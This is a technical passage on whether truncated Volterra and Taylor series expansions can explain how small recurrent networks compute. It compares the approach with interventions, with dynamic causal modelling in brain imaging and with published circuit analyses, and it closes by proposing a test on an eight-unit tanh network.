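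One can limit the claim that a truncated expansion is valid to a stated range of inputs. This is reasonable if the range is fixed before the error is measured and includes the inputs that later tests will use. Deleting an input by setting it to its operating-point value x* is usually safe because it moves the inputs closer to the operating point, whereas replacing one word with another can move them much further away.

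A fitted polynomial can match a network's outputs without reflecting how the network computes them. Suppose a network reads two tokens from a vocabulary of 113, each encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying each coordinate of the first vector by each coordinate of the second gives 12,769 products, and each ordered pair of tokens makes a different one equal 1 and the rest 0. A fitted second-order polynomial can therefore reproduce any function of the two tokens, whatever mechanism computes it. Agreement is better evidence about the mechanism when the coefficients are derived from the network's weights rather than fitted to its outputs.

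### Short lists and cancelling terms

A small network built by hand shows how a short list can mislead. It has five tanh units and multiplies the present input by the previous one. One unit stores the input for a step:

m_t = tanh(x_t)

The other four units form the multiplier of Lin and colleagues, with a bias of 0.66. Each receives m_{t-1} and x_t with a different combination of signs.

Up to third order, the Volterra series of the output has only one term, x_t x_{t-1}, with a coefficient of 1. For x_t = 0.3 and x_{t-1} = 0.2, this term gives 0.060, while the network gives 0.054.

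Each multiplier unit passes on both inputs linearly, which makes eight first-order trees. For these inputs, each tree contributes 0.065 or 0.043 in magnitude, more than any other tree in the expansion, but their sum is always zero. The four trees that form the product contribute only 0.015 each. Keeping only the eight largest trees would therefore give an approximate output of zero for every pair of inputs.

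Trained networks can rely on the same kind of cancellation. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that combine a sequence of k elements of a finite group, such as rotations and reflections of a triangle. In a two-layer network with polynomial units of degree k, each unit computes the required product of all k inputs along with extraneous terms. Marchetti and colleagues prove that, with enough units, the best solution makes the extraneous terms cancel exactly. (The proof assumes that units keep the feature they first learned.)

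Merging all the trees that multiply the same inputs solves the problem in the five-unit network, but it does not help when different products cancel, as successive orders of the tanh series do for large inputs. One then has to judge a group of terms by how much the output changes when the group is removed, rather than by the size of its coefficients.

### Terms and parts of the network

Each weight enters many terms of the expansion, so a term is not a separate component of the network. In the scalar recurrence without a bias, raising the recurrent weight w from 0.5 to 0.55 multiplies the linear coefficient of the previous input by 1.1 and that of the input ten steps back by 2.6. It also changes almost every nonlinear coefficient. No change to w can remove one term without changing others.

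The reply is to group terms into sets that an intervention can remove. Suppose one clamps a unit at its resting value, so that its deviation is zero at every step. The other units still rest where they did before, and every tree that avoids the clamped unit keeps its value. The kernels of the clamped network are therefore exactly the sums over those trees. Similar interventions remove other groups:

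| Terms to remove | Intervention |
|---|---|
| All trees through one unit | Clamp the unit at its resting value |
| All trees through one unit during certain steps | Clamp the unit during those steps only |
| All trees that use one connection | Hold the signal on that connection at its resting value |
| All trees that use one learned feature | Remove the state's deviation along that feature's direction |

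For a single product of two inputs, one can instead change the inputs and measure their interaction. Keeping the changes small isolates the interaction's second-order part.

In the five-unit network, clamping the unit that receives m_{t-1} + x_t raises the output by 0.079, from 0.054 to 0.133. Removing the trees through that unit predicts, to third order, a rise of 0.076. This rise can't be predicted from the merged term x_t x_{t-1} alone. Because each of the four units supplies a quarter of the product, that term might suggest a fall of about 0.015. Merged terms can therefore predict the effects of changing inputs, but trees are needed to predict the effects of changing units.

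Grouping by learned feature may give shorter lists than grouping by unit. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network whose units square their pre-activations and whose recurrent weights connect only parts of the state that belong to the same feature. Some of their trained networks came close to this arrangement. However, grouping this way requires first finding the features, which the series does not supply.

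Their construction also raises the question of what to truncate. It combines one new element per step, using only pairwise products, and its width does not grow with k. But the answer for k elements is a product of k inputs, so a third-order Volterra series does no better than a constant guess for four or more elements. Repeated application of the second-order update gives a short explanation of the computation, which is obscured when the update is unrolled into a series.

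### Interventions that move the operating point

Researchers often ablate a unit by setting it to zero rather than to its resting value. If the unit normally rests at 0.6 and feeds another with a weight of 1, this lowers the second unit's pre-activation by 0.6. If that pre-activation was 0.6, it falls to 0 and the second unit's second-order Taylor coefficient changes from −0.38 to 0, so the expansion around the resting value may no longer apply.

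The scalar recurrence with w = 0.5 and a resting state of 0.462 shows that an expansion can predict the effect of a change on the state accurately but get its effect on a coefficient wrong. Removing the recurrence's bias of 0.269 is equivalent to adding an input of −0.269 at every step, so the original expansion can be used to predict the result. To third order, it puts the new resting state at −0.022, close to the true value of 0. But it also predicts that the total coefficient of x_t x_{t-1} moves from −0.286 to −0.304, when the true coefficient becomes zero. A test that compared only the states would not detect this error.

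Re-expanding around the new resting state gives the right coefficient, but it produces a new series for an altered network. Its success is not evidence that the old terms explained the original network. Re-expansion is more useful for diagnosing a failed prediction. If the new series works where the old one did not, the intervention probably moved the operating point too far.

Some interventions change the dynamics altogether. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the critical pairs of eigenvalues that accompanied the network's orbit disappeared, as expected if the network had returned to a single fixed point. The altered and unaltered networks started from the same state and received the same noise. Manipulating neurons outside the relevant populations did not stop the switching, and strengthening the kick neurons made the state overshoot. These results are good evidence that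 the kick neurons matter, even though a series around the original fixed point might not have predicted them.

Clamping units at their resting values does not move the operating point, but it measures only what a unit's variation contributes. It leaves out the effect of the unit's constant level, which may keep other units sensitive to their inputs.

### Dynamic causal modelling

Brain-imaging researchers have read Taylor coefficients as connections for more than twenty years. *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003) introduced a method for estimating how brain regions influence one another from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Let z be the activity of the regions and u the experimental inputs, such as a moving image. The rate of change of z is an unknown nonlinear function F(z, u), which the method replaces with a bilinear approximation:

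dz/dt = (A + Σ u_j B^(j)) z + C u

Arhin and Sanyal (2026), in *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes*, write the coefficients as derivatives of F at an operating point. An entry of A, ∂F_i/∂z_k, is the influence of region k on region i. An entry of C, ∂F_i/∂u_j, is the direct effect of input j on region i. An entry of B^(j), the second derivative ∂²F_i/∂z_k∂u_j, is the change in the strength of the connection from region k to region i when input j is present.

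The bilinear form leaves out some second-order terms. If F were a tanh layer, its second-order part would be a multiple of (Wz + Uu)², which contains (Wz)², 2(Wz) ⊙ (Uu) and (Uu)². The approximation keeps only the middle product, although all three share the same Taylor coefficient. *Effective connectivity between superior temporal gyrus and Heschl’s gyrus* points out that a bilinear model has the related weakness of not specifying where in the brain a modulatory influence comes from.

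*Nonlinear dynamic causal models for fMRI* (Stephan, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) added products of two regions' activity to the model, which let one region control the connection between two others. In an experiment on attention to motion, the best explanation was that activity in the posterior parietal cortex gated the connection from visual area V1 to visual area V5. In a second experiment, on binocular rivalry, activity in the middle frontal gyrus modulated interactions among visual areas. Bayesian model selection, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, favoured the nonlinear models in both cases.

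This is a precedent for treating second-order coefficients as parts of a mechanism, but the method truncates the expansion of the update, as in the recurrent network of Marchetti and colleagues. Even a bilinear update multiplies the state by an input at every moment, so its Volterra series has terms of every order. The precedent therefore supports describing a mechanism with a short list of terms in the update, rather than a short list of products of past inputs.

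Fales, Song and Lazar (2026), in *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity*, criticize the standard method on several grounds. Researchers have to specify the possible connections in advance, so the method cannot discover interactions they left out. Different coefficients may produce the same signal, and there has been little theory about when this happens. The fitting procedure also usually assumes the uncertainty is Gaussian, which can make the results look too certain.

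Fales and colleagues propose a simpler model of blood flow and a sampling method that does not assume a Gaussian shape. The new blood-flow model uses a fixed response curve, which is close to the first-order Volterra approximation of the standard one. They simulated data from both models of blood flow and fitted each dataset with both methods:

| Method | Blood-flow model behind the data | True coefficients inside the 95% intervals | Mean squared error of the predicted signal |
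|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 70–72% | 0.0019 |
| Standard | Simplified | 36–49% | 0.0021 |
| Simplified | Simplified | 96–97% | 0.006 |
| Simplified | Standard | 64–75% | 0.036 |

With the wrong blood-flow model, the standard method still predicted the signal very closely, but its intervals missed more than half of the true coefficients. Some of these misses occurred because the intervals were too narrow, since they missed more than a quarter of the coefficients even with the right model. The simulated signals also differed in size, so the errors in the last column are only roughly comparable between datasets. Still, the results show that a close match to the output is weak evidence that the estimated coefficients are correct.

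Fales and colleagues also prove that one can recover their model's coefficients from noiseless data under certain conditions. The main requirements on the experiment are that each stimulus lasts long enough and that the stimulus combinations vary enough to separate A from the B matrices. The proof also assumes properties of the system, such as distinct real eigenvalues.

Arhin and Sanyal stress that any conclusion depends on the chosen regions, inputs, connections and blood-flow model. Their method addresses a different problem, that of unusual participants and falsely selected connections. It gives unusual estimates less weight and estimates the probability that each effect is nonzero. In data from a gambling experiment, adjusting for the version of the task changed these probabilities more than the average coefficients, which remained stable. A short list of important connections may therefore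 be less stable than the coefficients.

Recurrent networks avoid much of this difficulty. Their weights are known, so one can calculate the kernels instead of inferring them from an indirect signal, and one can intervene on any unit. The criticism applies more strongly to polynomials fitted to a network's outputs. It also applies to any attempt to infer trees from kernels, because different networks can share the same kernels.

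### Circuits found without a series

Most researchers who look for circuits use interventions rather than expansions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an automated method that ablates components one after another and compares the remaining circuit's output with the original network's. This takes a lot of computation in a deep network, especially when each ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input.

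Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, analysed a tanh network of 256 units that adds two numbers modulo 113. The network reads a, then b, then an equals sign. After training on 30% of the pairs, it learned to answer the rest. Rangamani took Fourier transforms of the embeddings, hidden states and output weights, and found the same six frequencies in all of them. For each frequency ω, the final state contains a combination of cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b), with fitting errors between 0.3% and 1.7%. Twelve directions in the input and output weights and 32 in the recurrent weights were enough for perfect accuracy.

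Removing any single frequency from the output layer left the accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing the frequencies cumulatively gave accuracies of 100%, 100%, 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and finally 0.9%, which is chance. Testing only single removals would therefore have made every frequency look unimportant. The intervention was less selective in the earlier layers, where removing one frequency weakened others.

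A second-order expansion could represent this computation, because

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

The cosine and sine of the sum need four products per frequency, or 24 in total, each with one factor from a and one from b. In terms of individual tokens, the same computation uses all 12,769 products, but the table of their coefficients for each possible answer would have rank 12, two for each frequency. Factorising a second-order kernel might therefore have revealed the frequencies. The equals sign may help create this kernel, because its constant input at the last step can move tanh away from zero even without a bias. The accuracy of a Taylor expansion would depend on how far the units saturate, which Rangamani did not measure.

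The recurrent networks in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* are much smaller but less suited to a series expansion. They have ReLU units and no biases, and they find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. By analyzing the linear pieces of a model with 10 parameters and two inputs, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter model with 98.5% accuracy, but they only partly understand a 432-parameter model that takes ten numbers as input and has 95.3% accuracy.

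One piece they found in the largest of these models uses two units, whose values g and e approximately follow

g_t = ReLU(g_{t-1} + e_{t-1})

e_t = ReLU(x_t − g_{t-1} − e_{t-1})

The sum g + e is the larger of its previous value and the new input, so it holds the running maximum (or zero, if no input has been positive). This is essentially the peak-hold system, whose memory does not fade. A Taylor series would not recover this rule. The ReLU has a kink at zero input, so it has no derivative there, and around any point away from the kinks the network is exactly linear, so all its higher-order kernels are zero. A polynomial fitted to the ten inputs would probably need many terms to express the rule, which the network implements directly with two units.

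The Alignment Research Center also has a stricter standard for explanations. An explanation should make it possible to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Listing features or kernel terms is not enough to meet this standard. The researchers would regard meeting it for the 432-parameter model as a major breakthrough.

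*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* combines time-limited ablations with Jacobians computed along the network's trajectory. In tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the working circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting units by correlation. In anatomically constrained networks trained on recordings from the visual system, it linked VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, to processing unexpected stimuli. Analyses that ignored time missed some contributions that occurred only at particular times.

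Computing the Jacobian at each step already uses part of the series approach, because each Jacobian gives the first-order expansion around the state at that step. A first-order series with a fixed centre gives a connection the same strength at every step, so it could not show that strength changing. A second-order series could show the changes approximately if the state stayed close enough to the centre, because its second-order terms describe how the Jacobian changes as the state moves away from the centre.

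*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) partly explains a convolutional recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Certain channels of the hidden state store planned moves. High activity at a square means a box there will be pushed in the channel's direction. The weights between these channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a plan and remove its last few steps, so another plan can emerge.

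A first-order expansion would probably show the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next, since these are ordinary linear connections before the nonlinearity. It would not explain how one plan replaces another, because the two plans' contributions add together in a linear model. Second- or third-order terms might capture the start of the competition between plans, but if the network can settle on either of two plans for the same recent input, a series around one cannot describe the other. Taufeeque and colleagues also had to discover what the channels represent before the weights between them made sense.

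### A test on a small tanh network

None of these studies compares a truncated Volterra series with a tanh network under intervention, but a small experiment could. Train a network of eight tanh units, with biases and a linear output, to report x_t x_{t-4}, the product of the present input and the input from four steps ago. Let the inputs vary independently between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has 89 parameters, and over 12 lags its output has 454 distinct terms up to third order (12 linear, 78 quadratic and 364 cubic), few enough to examine individually. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

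1. Find the resting state under zero input and calculate the kernels from the weights, one order at a time. Check a few entries by making small changes to the inputs.
2. Compare the series with the network on new sequences, with the inputs scaled by 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Choose the range in which the error is acceptable before doing anything else.
3. Merge the trees that multiply the same inputs. Then remove terms from the series, each time dropping the one whose loss increases the error least. Leave the other coefficients unchanged, since refitting them would allow them to compensate for the missing terms.
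4. Group the trees by unit and by connection, and use the groups to predict the effect of clamping each unit, each pair of units and each recurrent connection. Include clamps that last only three steps, and set some units to zero instead of their resting values.

Pairs are necessary because removing one frequency hardly changed the modular-addition network. The removal in step 3 should also be compared with removal in two simpler orders, by coefficient size and at random.

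The score should measure changes in the output, since many interventions change it only slightly and a prediction of no change would then seem accurate. If Δ is the true change and Δ' the predicted one, a suitable score is

1 − Σ(Δ' − Δ)² / ΣΔ²

where the sums run over inputs and interventions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no change scores 0. For the clamped unit in the five-unit multiplier, the trees score 0.999 on the single example above. The guess that the output loses a quarter of the product scores −0.42.

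Comparing these scores with those of a first-order expansion around the network's actual states would show whether the fixed centre is the main source of error. Comparing them with those of a cubic polynomial fitted to the outputs would show how much accuracy the Taylor coefficients lose on ordinary inputs. The fitted polynomial can predict the effect of changing an input, but not of clamping a unit, because its terms do not correspond to particular units.

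One might require that 20 or fewer groups of trees reproduce 95% of the variance of the output, and that the same groups score at least 0.9 on interventions not used to choose them. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so one should set them in advance and repeat the experiment with perhaps ten trained networks. If the full third-order series passes but the short list of groups fails, the expansion is accurate but spread over too many groups to read as a circuit. If the short list matches the outputs but fails under intervention, it only summarises the network's behaviour.

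A task on which the method should fail would also help. A second network could learn to store one bit until a new input changes it. A series around one of the two stored states should predict the network's response to small disturbances but fail when an input or a clamp switches the bit. Between these extremes, one could train networks to multiply inputs spaced further and further apart, which requires longer memory, and record where the scores begin to fall.
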